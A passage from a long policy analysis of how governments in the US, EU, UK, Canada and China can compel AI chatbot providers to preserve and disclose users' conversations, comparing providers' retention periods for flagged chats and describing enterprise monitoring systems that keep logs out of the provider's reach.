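A government can also pressure whatever part of the company it can reach. Canadian police ordered the local arm of the French cloud company OVH to produce customer data held on servers in Europe and Australia. OVH objected that French law forbids it to hand evidence to foreign authorities outside official channels. An Ontario court upheld the order anyway, and Canada Regulatory Review's *Bill C-22 strengthening Canada’s lawful access regime* reports that the judgment is under appeal. If the judgment stands, a company with a Canadian office will find it harder to argue that only its foreign parent can access the data.

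OpenAI's Irish company has tried to direct foreign demands through the Irish legal system. OpenAI's *Law enforcement policy* (2025) required authorities outside Ireland to go through diplomatic or other government channels and obtain the data by Irish legal process. The EU's new rules are meant to replace this process for European police.

### When a US court wants data stored in Europe

The CLOUD Act also established that American warrants can reach data stored abroad. Microsoft had refused to hand over emails stored in Dublin and won in a federal appeals court in 2016. Congress then required providers covered by the SCA to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it, so a US company can't put chats out of an American judge's reach by keeping them in Frankfurt.

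European law can conflict with an American warrant. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article still allows transfers on the GDPR's other grounds, including a narrow exception for important reasons of public interest. A provider therefore needs a legal basis other than the warrant itself for each disclosure.

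Suppose a US judge issues a warrant for a German user's chats. The CLOUD Act created a special procedure for challenging orders that conflict with foreign law, but only if the foreign country has an agreement with the United States. Germany has none, so the provider would have to ask the judge to weigh the two countries' interests under older common-law principles. The provider should at least ask prosecutors to request the chats through a mutual legal assistance treaty, which Article 48 of the GDPR accepts. If they refuse and the judge sides with them, the provider must violate either the US warrant or the GDPR.

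### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

Since 18 August 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to send orders directly to a provider's representative in another. The rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *European Production Orders and European Preservation Orders for electronic evidence* (2023). A production order requires the provider to hand over stored data, wherever the servers are. A preservation order requires it to keep specified data for 60 days, which the authority can extend by 30.

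| Data | Who can order production | For which crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Name, contact and payment details | A judge or public prosecutor | Any |
| IP addresses and times, solely to identify a user | A judge or public prosecutor | Any |
| Other traffic data, such as login history | A judge | Those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, plus some listed offences |
| Content | A judge | As for other traffic data |

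Police can also start the process if one of these officials validates the order. The provider has ten days to respond, or eight hours when someone's life or safety is in imminent danger. National law must allow fines of up to 2% of worldwide turnover for failing to comply.

This scheme largely avoids the American argument over classifier scores, because police must have a judge's approval and be investigating a fairly serious crime whether a score counts as traffic data or as content.

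The Regulation gives weaker protection against reverse prompt searches. An order whose only purpose is to identify someone does not have to name the user, and a prosecutor can issue it for any offence without a judge. A prosecutor might therefore send a provider a prompt and ask for the IP address of whoever wrote it. The provider could object that this means searching everyone's conversations, which goes far beyond looking up an address. The Regulation does not resolve this question, but it requires every order to be proportionate and to be one that could have been issued in a similar domestic case.

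#### Who can refuse an order

When police want content or traffic data, they normally have to notify authorities in the country where the provider's representative is based. Those authorities can refuse if legal privilege or press freedom protects the data, if the order would manifestly breach a fundamental right, if someone has already been tried for the same offence, or if the conduct is not a crime in their country. The last ground doesn't apply to listed categories of offence that carry at least three years in prison.

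But police do not have to notify anyone abroad if they reasonably believe that the crime took place in their own country and the user lives there. This covers most ordinary cases. For example, a French judge investigating a French user in France can send an order to Dublin without giving the Irish authorities a chance to object in advance.

The provider is poorly placed to fill this gap. It can point out errors, missing information, privilege or a conflict with non-EU law. But the certificate it receives omits the summary of the case and the reasons the order is necessary, and Salgado and colleagues warn that the provider may therefore be unable to see many defects. If the provider refuses to comply and the Irish authorities move to enforce the order, they can still decline enforcement because of a manifest breach of fundamental rights. That ground is not among the objections open to the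 provider.

The authority that issued the order normally informs the user, but it can delay or withhold that notice. Since providers must keep orders confidential, they may be unable to give European users the advance notice they promise Americans.

#### Whether chatbots are covered

The Regulation covers services that let users communicate with each other. It also covers services that store or process data for users, if storage is "a defining component" of the service. Orrick lists AI chatbots in the storage category but concedes that the definition is unclear and depends on the case.

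A chatbot company could argue that the e-Evidence Regulation does not cover it because its users communicate only with the provider, which is not enough according to Reed Smith's *Understanding the scope of the e-Evidence Regulation and Directive*. Storage must also be more than an ancillary function, and the company could say that people use a chatbot for answers and that the saved history is a convenience. Pinsent Masons reports that the European Commission regards ChatGPT as an online search engine under another law, which gives this argument some support.

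Coverage is even more likely for the big consumer products, which keep years of chats, uploaded files and memories for users to return to. Adding shared threads where users can message each other may be enough for a provider to be covered, because the communication test does not require the feature to be central. The case for coverage is much weaker for a service that deletes each prompt after answering it.

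Business customers get some protection because police must normally send the order to the company that decides how the data are used. A bank that builds on a provider's model, for example, would receive the order first. Police can go straight to the provider if they can't identify the bank or if contacting it might harm the investigation.

On the day the system took effect, Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reported significant gaps in the national laws of the Netherlands and many other countries. Without those laws, a judge may not know where to send an order. Denmark does not take part in the system.

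### EU limits on forcing companies to keep data

The Regulation covers only data that a provider already holds when it receives the order. It does not require general data retention or decryption, and the EU's Court of Justice would probably stop a member state from requiring much more.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an EU law that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for between six months and two years. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it held that countries can't require general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data to fight crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed such retention for a limited time when a country faces a genuine and serious threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. It also allowed, under some conditions, targeted retention and the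 retention of IP addresses.

The 2020 judgment applied similar limits to companies that host content, so it is relevant to chatbots even if they are not communications services. A law ordering AI companies to keep all prompts in case police need them would be even harder to defend than the laws in these cases, because it would cover what people wrote.

These rulings restrict what governments can force companies to keep. A safety log that a provider keeps for its own reasons falls under the GDPR's separate storage limits, and police can order the provider to hand it over while it exists.

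### The UK's power to require technical changes

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, British ministers issue interception warrants that a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve. The Act applies to foreign companies that serve people in the UK. Its definition of a telecommunications service includes helping people create, manage or store communications, so a chatbot company should expect the government to claim that the Act covers it.

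The Act defines content to include data associated with a communication that reveal anything about its meaning. A violence score seems to fit this definition, so British law gives providers a better basis than American law does for treating scores like the conversation itself. A retention notice, which can make a company keep records for up to 12 months, covers communications data but not content.

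A British technical capability notice can require a company to maintain the ability to assist with warrants, including by removing encryption it has applied itself. The company normally can't reveal that it has received one. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users after press reports that the government had demanded access to the data it protected. Amendments passed in 2024 also allow ministers to require companies to give advance warning of changes that would reduce access, so an AI company planning to make its logs unreadable to its own staff might have to tell the British government first.

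These powers are defensible, since a warrant is useless if the company can't carry it out. But a weakness built for British police may affect users elsewhere, who have no say in it.

### Canada's Bill C-22

Canada is close to adopting similar powers. Geist (2026) reports in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that the Senate passed Bill C-22 by 58 votes to 6 on 3 December 2026, but amended it, so it has gone back to the House of Commons. Bill C-22 is separate from the online safety bill that would produce guidelines on reporting dangerous users.

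Canada's *Bill C-22* (2026), as approved by the House of Commons in June, applies to anyone who provides an electronic service to people in Canada. Such services include creating, storing and processing information, so the bill covers chatbots. The cabinet could designate classes of "core providers" and require them to build tools for extracting data. The list of classes is empty so far. The public safety minister could also impose the same duties on any individual provider through a secret order lasting up to two years, if the Intelligence Commissioner approves.

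Under the bill, core providers might have to keep metadata for up to six months. The bill excludes anything that would reveal the "substance, meaning or purpose" of what users transmit, and this exclusion should cover prompts and probably classifier scores. *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026) reports that the Senate's national security committee rejected a proposal to limit retention to data that companies already collect.

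A provider would have to decrypt text only if it supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it. Customer-held keys would therefore offer protection that ordinary encryption on the provider's servers would not. The bill also excuses companies from having to create a "systemic vulnerability". Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed ruling out all compelled decryption under this part of the bill, but lost by 49 votes to 13.

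Supporters of Bill C-22 say that Canada is catching up. *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part I* (Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt, 2026) calls the bill long overdue, and a witness told a parliamentary committee that Canada is the only western democracy without a comprehensive framework of this kind (Government of Canada Publications). These arguments support having a law, but not every power in this bill. The Senate added a rule that each obligation must be necessary and proportionate. Although the government opposed the rule, the House should keep it, because so much of the bill's effect depends on regulations that nobody has written.

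The bill would also let a judge authorise police to ask a foreign company for account or transmission data, based on reasonable suspicion. OpenAI could decline such a request, but the power would still be useful to Canadian police because the SCA allows American companies to answer voluntarily.

### China's duty to log, identify and assist

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a provider finds a user engaged in illegal activity, Article 14 requires it to warn the user or restrict or end the service, to keep the relevant records, and to report to the authorities. Article 19 requires providers to give inspectors the necessary technical and data support.

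The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months and to assist the police and state security agencies. It also requires many online services to verify users' real identities, and separate rules from 2022 extend this requirement to services that generate synthetic text and images.

Article 11 of the measures forbids providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping prompts that can identify a user. But these rules protect people mainly from providers, since the state decides which retention is lawful.

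Canada's bill limits retention to six months and excludes content, and police generally need a judge's order to obtain the data. China requires providers to retain data for at least six months and to assist the authorities even without a court's approval. A Chinese provider has little room to protect a user by refusing a demand, keeping less data or not knowing who the user is.

### One prompt under two legal systems

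Suppose a man in Leipzig asks an American chatbot to write a Holocaust denial leaflet for him to hand out. The chatbot's provider has its European representative in Dublin. Producing such material for distribution is a crime in Germany, with a maximum sentence of three years, but the First Amendment protects it in the United States.

If German police used mutual legal assistance, US officials could refuse because the case concerns speech protected under US law. Under the e-Evidence Regulation, assuming it covers the chatbot, a German judge can send a production order to the provider in Dublin. The offense carries a maximum prison sentence of three years, which just meets the threshold for ordering the content of conversations. German authorities do not have to notify the Irish authorities, because the crime and the user are both in Germany.

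The provider's best objection is that the Stored Communications Act (SCA) forbids it to give content to a foreign government. It has ten days to file this objection. If the judge wants to maintain the order, a German court must review it, and disclosure is suspended during the review. The provider can't rely on the First Amendment, which protects the user's speech from the American government but does not forbid a company to disclose it. It also can't object merely because the servers are in America. The court would weigh American interests against Germany's close connection to the case, and would probably uphold the order. If the SCA does not cover chatbots, the provider has almost no grounds to object.

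The provider should then disclose only what the order covers, as with an American warrant. If the order covers one week of a user's prompts and replies, the provider should not hand over the user's other chats, flags or memory file.

A user in Thailand who asks for a satirical poem about the king could face a charge carrying up to 15 years in prison. Thailand has no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, so the provider can refuse to disclose the poem and tell police to use mutual legal assistance. The Stored Communications Act would allow the provider to volunteer the user's name and IP address, but it should withhold those too, because they may be all the police need to make an arrest. Refusing is harder for a company with employees in Bangkok, whom the authorities could threaten.

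*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* argues that a provider's retention choices, not a legal right, protect a conversation. That understates the legal protection Americans probably have after *Chatrie*, but it is nearly true for the man in Thailand. The provider can help him most before any demand arrives, by deleting chats promptly and by not training a classifier to detect insults to the king. Such a classifier would not prevent violence or fraud, and its flags would give the police a list of people to arrest.

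## Deciding how long to keep flagged conversations

Deleting chats promptly would protect the man in Thailand, but it could also destroy evidence about a user who was planning a shooting. Providers make this trade-off when they set retention periods, long before they know which conversations will matter.

### Current periods

Most large providers say clearly how long they keep ordinary chats but not how long they keep chats their safety systems have flagged. Anthropic is an exception, with separate limits for flagged text and for classifier scores. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) sets a three-year limit for human-reviewed chats, whatever the reason for the review. Microsoft gives no separate retention period for flagged Copilot chats, and users can't opt out of human review when the company suspects a violation.

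xAI (2025), now SpaceXAI, promised in its consumer FAQ to remove deleted Grok chats within 30 days. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes the same period from the company's newer privacy policy. It also quotes Meta's policy, which sets no fixed period.

| Provider | Ordinary chats | Flagged or reviewed chats | Reasons for keeping data longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years | Law, disputes, enforcing its rules |
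| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | No stated period | Security, law |
| OpenAI (API) | Abuse monitoring logs up to 30 days | No separate period | Law, protecting its services or other people from harm |
| Google (Gemini) | 18 months unless the user changes the setting; 72 hours for temporary chats | Reviewed chats up to 3 years, even if the user deletes the originals | Security, preventing fraud and abuse, law |
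| Microsoft (Copilot) | 18 months by default in the older app; no stated period in the version released in August 2026 | No stated period | Not stated |
| Meta (Meta AI) | No fixed period | No fixed period | Safety, investigations, legal requests |
| xAI (Grok) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | No stated period | Safety, security, law |

A provider that states no retention period might keep its records for longer than Anthropic's seven years, even though that figure looks harsh in this table. Anthropic can also exceed its own limits, because it reserves the right to keep chats for as long as it needs to combat violations.

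Users can also lengthen these periods without realising it. If they press the thumbs-down button under a Claude answer, Anthropic keeps the related data for five years. If they allow training, it may keep their new and resumed chats in de-identified form for up to five years. Turning the setting off later doesn't remove their chats from training runs that have already started. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, business customers get no shorter limits for flagged chats, and those using its strongest models must let it keep everything else for some time.

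### How the period determines the size of the archive

The number of records a demand could reach equals the number the provider flags each day multiplied by the number of days it keeps them. If users start 100 million chats a day and the provider flags 0.1% of them for violations of any kind, it adds 100,000 records a day.

| Records | New each day | Days kept | Total held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of all chats | 100 million | 30 | 3 billion |
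| Text of flagged chats | 100,000 | 730 (2 years) | 73 million |
| Scores of flagged chats | 100,000 | 2,555 (7 years) | About 256 million |

The first row is calculated as if the provider deleted every chat after 30 days. Most people leave their history in place, so a real archive would be much larger. If the provider kept every chat for 18 months, the default at Google and in Microsoft's older app, the archive would hold about 55 billion chats.

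Which records to keep can matter more than how long to keep them. In 2024, Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data* gave a seven-year retention period for safety scores and did not limit it to flagged chats. At 100 million chats a day, with one score per chat, that would come to about 256 billion scores. Limiting the period to flagged chats would reduce that total by a factor of 1,000 without shortening the period. A more accurate classifier also helps, since halving the number of flags shrinks the archive as much as halving the retention period.

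The provider of a growing service can also underestimate how many flagged chats it will eventually hold under a long retention period. If traffic had doubled every year to reach 100 million chats a day, the provider would hold only about 40 million flagged chats, because there were fewer chats to flag in earlier years. If traffic then stayed at that level, the total would rise to about 73 million.

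Even a 0.1% flag rate can affect a large share of users if the provider keeps flagged chats for two years. Someone who starts three chats a day has about 2,200 in that time, and the provider would flag two of them on average. If flags fell at random, about 89% of such users would have at least one flagged chat on file, compared with about 9% if the provider kept flagged chats for only 30 days. Real flags probably cluster in fewer accounts, but many ordinary users would still have one.

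### Why the smaller archive can reveal more

In this example, the provider has about 40 times as many chats in its 30-day archive as in its flagged archive. But the flagged archive goes back 24 times as far, and it is mostly about violence, sex, self-harm and crime, because those are the subjects of the provider's rules. An investigator might learn from a month of someone's ordinary chats what he cooked and how he wrote to his landlord, but could learn the worst things he had said from two years of his flagged chats.

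Flagged conversations are more misleading when the user has deleted the rest of their history. Suppose Martin Hale, whose former manager's car burned, had cleared his history a month before the detective asked for it. The detective would see the two flagged conversations about violence, which the provider had kept, but not the hundreds of harmless ones, including drafts of his novel, that explained them. A provider that keeps a flagged chat should therefore also keep enough of the surrounding conversation to show what the user was doing, even though this means storing slightly more text.

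### Ways to keep less

A provider can set different retention periods for different harms. Spam campaigns often show up within weeks, whereas eight months passed between OpenAI's ban on Van Rootselaar's account and the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Suppose 70,000 of the 100,000 daily flags are for spam and fraud. If the provider kept those for 90 days and the rest for two years, the flagged archive would shrink from 73 million chats to about 28 million. Investigators would mainly lose old fraud cases, because victims may take months to notice or report a scam. They would also lose any threat the classifier had mislabelled as spam. Child-abuse reports need their own rule, since the law requires providers to preserve them for a year.

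A second option is to delete the text after a reviewer clears it. This protects the people with the strongest claim to deletion, but investigators could not reconsider a mistake. The reviewer who dismissed Hale's flag might have judged it differently after the fire. The company would also lose examples that could help its classifier flag fewer conversations by mistake. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allows it to use flagged chats for this purpose, including to train safety models. A reasonable compromise is to keep cleared text for another 30 days, so a second reviewer can check a sample, and then keep only a note that a reviewer dismissed the flag.

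Clearance helps only if someone reviews the flags. Reviewing 100,000 flags a day at five minutes each would take more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. Most flags would probably never get a human decision, so the provider also needs a default date for deleting flagged conversations that nobody has read.

Separating the text from the user's identity works better for research than for enforcement. Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, who can judge whether Gemini's answers were harmful without knowing who asked. But investigators can't warn a victim, ban a user or notice that he has returned if they can't tell who wrote the text. If the provider replaces names with codes and keeps the list matching them in a separate system, its staff can still act on serious cases, but a court can order it to use the list to identify a user. The provider can prevent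 that only by destroying the list, and even then the text may identify the user if he typed his name, employer or address.

If the provider keeps the scores but deletes the text, it can still recognise an account with a long record of violence flags, but nobody can read the conversations. Investigators lose almost all the evidence, because a score can't prove what someone threatened to do or to whom. Scores are also hard to compare over time, since 0.94 from a 2026 classifier may not mean the same as 0.94 from its replacement. A count of confirmed violations would be a fairer way to recognise repeat offenders, and almost as useful.

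### Testing a period against European law

Under the GDPR's storage limitation rule, companies may keep personal data in a form that identifies people only for as long as their purpose requires. The rule sets no fixed period, so the provider has to justify each one it chooses. Google lists detecting and preventing fraud, abuse and security risks among its legitimate interests. That is a good reason to keep some flagged chats, but it doesn't explain why a provider should keep them for three years rather than one.

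The best evidence would come from the provider's own access records. If they show that staff almost never open flagged spam conversations after 90 days but regularly return to violent ones after a year, the provider could defend a long retention period for violence, but the same period would be hard to justify for spam. The possibility that police will one day want the records is a poor reason to keep them, because it applies equally to every conversation and sets no time limit.

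On this test, keeping logs for 30 days to detect repeated attacks seems easy to defend. Two years is plausible for confirmed threats, but too long for a flag that a reviewer has dismissed. Keeping scores for seven years is the hardest to justify. Anthropic could argue for keeping records of people it has banned, because some offenders return after a long gap and legal disputes can arise late, but those reasons don't justify keeping records of everyone whose chat a classifier once flagged.

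A chat with the names removed is still personal data under the GDPR if the provider can reconnect it to its author using a separate list. Scores linked to an account are personal data too. Companies must also tell users how long they will keep personal data, and may instead describe how they decide only if they can't give a period. Meta might struggle to explain why it can't give a period for chatbot conversations when several competitors do.

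### How a lawsuit stopped OpenAI deleting chats

A lawsuit can suddenly override a provider's retention schedule. In the United States, a company that expects to be sued must preserve relevant evidence, and a judge can penalise it for failing to do so. The resulting pause in deletion is called a legal hold.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and later wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often the chatbot reproduced them. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all its logs, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected to a "carte blanche" order and cited privacy laws around the world. By May, it still had not said whether it would take either step without an order.

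On 13 May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, to preserve and segregate all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even when a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it to delete them. She declined to reconsider a few days later. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* notes that she thought it too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate.

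OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, along with most API use, so it most affected the people with the least control over their data. It did not cover Enterprise and Edu customers, or API customers with zero data retention, whose text OpenAI had never stored.

#### The "mass surveillance" objection

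Two ChatGPT users tried to intervene. Gizmodo's *Judge Says Requiring ChatGPT to Save Chat Logs* reports that Wang rejected a business owner's request because his company had not used a lawyer. The other user argued that the order would create a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Wang replied that the user had not explained how making a private company retain data "for the limited purposes of litigation" could do that.

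Her answer is right that the order gave no government agency access to the chats. OpenAI kept them in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. But the order also created an archive that police could ask for. OpenAI said it could use the data only to meet its legal obligations, which include complying with search warrants. A detective with a valid warrant might have obtained chats that the user had deleted months earlier, so the user's worry was reasonable, although his phrase exaggerated it.

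For 136 days, until 26 September, the order required OpenAI to preserve newly deleted chats. If users had deleted 5% of 100 million chats a day, the archive would have grown by about 680 million chats.

On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein refused to overturn the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some may, but many others delete chats about their health or their marriage. Stein's point is a better reason to preserve a sample of deleted chats than to preserve all of them.

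#### How the order ended

In October 2025, the parties agreed to narrow the order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to preserve logs from 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to almost 90 website domains listed by the news organisations, wherever the users were.

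OpenAI therefore went back to honoring European users' deletions, but it kept the chats that Americans had deleted that summer. OpenAI says the remaining data date from April to September 2025. They probably begin in April because chats that users had deleted shortly before the order had not yet been permanently deleted.

#### The 20 million chats

The 20 million chats that OpenAI had to give the plaintiffs came from its ordinary archive. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, they date from December 2022 to November 2024 and exclude deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tens of billions of logs to draw on. The sample was therefore at most about one chat in a thousand.

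OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs' work and hand over only those. Wang rejected this, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. A full sample makes it possible to measure how often ChatGPT copies articles, which can't be done using only the chats in which it did. It also lets the plaintiffs' experts read millions of conversations unrelated to the case. A strict confidentiality order limits what the experts can do with the conversations, but Anderson Kill says it is unclear how thoroughly OpenAI removed identifying details.

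In March 2026, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) says the logs predate OpenAI's filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently discovered them. A provider that doesn't know what data it holds can't delete it on schedule or give a judge an accurate account of it.

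In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted or compressed billions of conversations and had continued deleting some after Wang's order. They also complained that OpenAI had removed so much from the 20 million logs that they were "unusable". O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that a lawyer for the Daily News accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence". These are one side's allegations, but they show the risk a company takes if it keeps a promise to delete data after a lawsuit has begun.

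The motion also disputes what OpenAI could search. In May 2025, the company told the court it had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content, but the plaintiffs say an OpenAI witness later contradicted this. Four months after the company's statement, federal agents obtained the warrant that identified a ChatGPT user by his Sherlock Holmes prompt. The warrant may not contradict the statement, since finding one dated prompt is much easier than finding every copied article. Still, a company that tells a court it can't search its logs should expect later investigators to cite any evidence that it can.

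A provider can reduce these problems by writing down its deletion schedule before anyone sues and building a way to exempt particular records from it. If OpenAI had been able to offer Wang a small, anonymised sample of deleted chats in January 2025, she might not have ordered it to keep them all.

### Preservation demands from investigators

Investigators can suspend deletion without going to a judge. Under section 2703(f) of the Stored Communications Act, a government agency can require a provider to keep its existing records for 90 days while the agency seeks a warrant or other legal process. The agency can extend that period by another 90 days. It doesn't have to show any evidence of a crime or tell the user.

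The detective investigating Hale could send such a demand with his first subpoena, before he had enough evidence for a warrant. A chat the provider would have deleted after 30 days could then remain stored for about seven months. The detective couldn't read it during that time, and the demand would not cover anything Hale wrote later.

The statute refers to "records and other evidence", which is broad enough to include flags, scores and reviewers' notes. If the provider receives a general demand for Hale's account, it should preserve all of these. Otherwise, under its normal schedule, it might delete the reviewer's note that he was writing a novel but keep the violence score.

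A user could argue that copying his chats for the police is a seizure under the Fourth Amendment. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the case about Yahoo's and Facebook's scans, the federal appeals court for California rejected that argument because the defendant could still reach his accounts, the police needed further legal process to see the contents, and he had accepted terms that allowed preservation. Someone who had already tried to delete a chat would have a better argument, because the preservation demand would override that decision.

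If Judge Corley's doubts about the SCA prevail, section 2703(f) won't bind chatbot companies either. They could still preserve records voluntarily, and most of them probably would. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is itself a crime.

Users will rarely hear about demands to preserve their data. Meta's *Information for law enforcement authorities*, for example, promises notice before the company discloses someone's data, with some exceptions, but preserving data is not disclosure. If the police never return with a warrant, the user may never learn that the provider kept a copy. Providers should therefore count preservation demands separately in their transparency reports and include how many led to a warrant.

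Section 2703(f) does not expressly limit how many accounts a preservation demand can cover, so an agency deciding whom to investigate could ask a provider to preserve every chat flagged for weapons in the meantime. That would turn a temporary safety archive into a long-term one without a judge's approval. The provider should insist that each demand name specific accounts and a date range, and ask a court to decide if the agency refuses.

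Short retention periods will probably lead police to send these demands earlier and more often. That is still better than keeping everyone's chats longer, because each demand should affect only the people under investigation. But the provider must delete the saved copy when the demand expires, which is easy to forget if someone has to do it by hand.

Bulk deletion can destroy records that a company is legally required to keep. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that in one test the coding tool Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. In response, Elon Musk promised to delete all user data uploaded until then, with "zero anything whatsoever" remaining. Customers had good reason to welcome this, but before a company wipes its servers, its lawyers need to check for preservation demands and legal holds and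 set aside the records they cover.

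## Building monitoring that the provider cannot read

A company can also protect its users by putting stored data out of its own reach. Google did this with Location History, the source of the data in *Chatrie*. In December 2023 it announced that it would move the records from its servers to users' phones, encrypt any backups, and cut the default period before automatic deletion from 18 months to three. After finishing the move, Google had no central database to search and could no longer answer geofence warrants.

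Police who have a suspect can still get a warrant to search his phone for his movements, but they can no longer ask Google who was near a credit union at a given hour. Ending searches of everyone while still allowing searches of particular people would be a good result for chatbots too. The change also made the data easier to lose. In March 2025 a technical fault erased some people's histories, and those without a backup could not recover them.

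AI companies have a harder task because a chatbot has to process a prompt to answer it, and safety monitoring has to compare many prompts. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced systems in which software compares the prompts and staff can't see the text.

### How businesses lost zero data retention and began to get it back

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable "Mythos-class" models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It began keeping prompts and responses for 30 days, even when customers used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Businesses could keep ZDR for older models.

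Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 as a result, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, would not run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its secret questions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that, to use the model, regulated firms would have had to notify their own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storing sensitive material.

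Anthropic expected this reaction. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, the company wrote that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering ZDR and previewed its monitoring system, Private Safety Processing. Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September.

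Anthropic's system is now in public beta (Kovacs, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, 24 November 2026). Customers can use it directly or through Amazon and Google, and Microsoft is due to follow. In the meantime, eligible businesses can have ordinary ZDR on the Fable models for their internal applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. On Amazon's Bedrock service, this lasts until 31 December 2026 for Fable 5 and 5.1.

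OpenAI was testing its system with early customers in August, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* names Microsoft and Databricks among them. The company planned to begin a wider rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. It is unclear whether either has happened.

### What happens to a prompt

Suppose a bank uses Claude with every option in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards switched on. After Claude answers an employee's prompt, the system moves the prompt and answer into cloud storage that the bank controls, encrypted with the bank's key. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

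Anthropic's software regularly analyses the recent traffic in that storage for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen an employee's login. If it finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security staff collect the alert, open the original conversations and work out what happened. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says banks wanted their own people to do this review because strict rules govern who may see some of the material.

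Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so the bank could also choose only some of them. What a government could get from Anthropic therefore depends on which options the bank has switched on. It also depends on the cloud platform, because Amazon and Google run the monitoring themselves in some versions of the service.

OpenAI's design differs mainly in what the provider learns. The customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI also gets a label giving the type of activity and its severity, which it uses to decide whether to restrict the account. A customer who disagrees with the decision can share the conversations in an appeal. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the text, encrypted with a key the customer controls.

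Google has a variant for one of its own models, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* says the company may keep prompts and responses inside the customer's cloud environment for up to 30 days. For customers with a negotiated master agreement, the terms give Google staff no right to review these logs. Google describes this as meeting zero data retention (ZDR) standards, although the logs exist and are not encrypted with the customer's key, so buyers can no longer assume that the term means nobody has a copy.

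All these systems still require software to read the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that a promise about employees doesn't cover what the company's systems can read. When the paper appeared in August, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how its software would read the data or published an independent audit. Their promises about staff access may well be true, but at that point customers had to take them on trust.

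### How much a customer's key protects

When a customer controls the encryption key, the provider can usually still decrypt the data because it has permission to use the key. In the setup described in Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with Google Cloud KMS*, the customer creates a key in Google's key-management service, then gives an Anthropic service account the right to encrypt and decrypt with it. Anthropic never needs a copy of the key, because its software can send Google a request for each operation.

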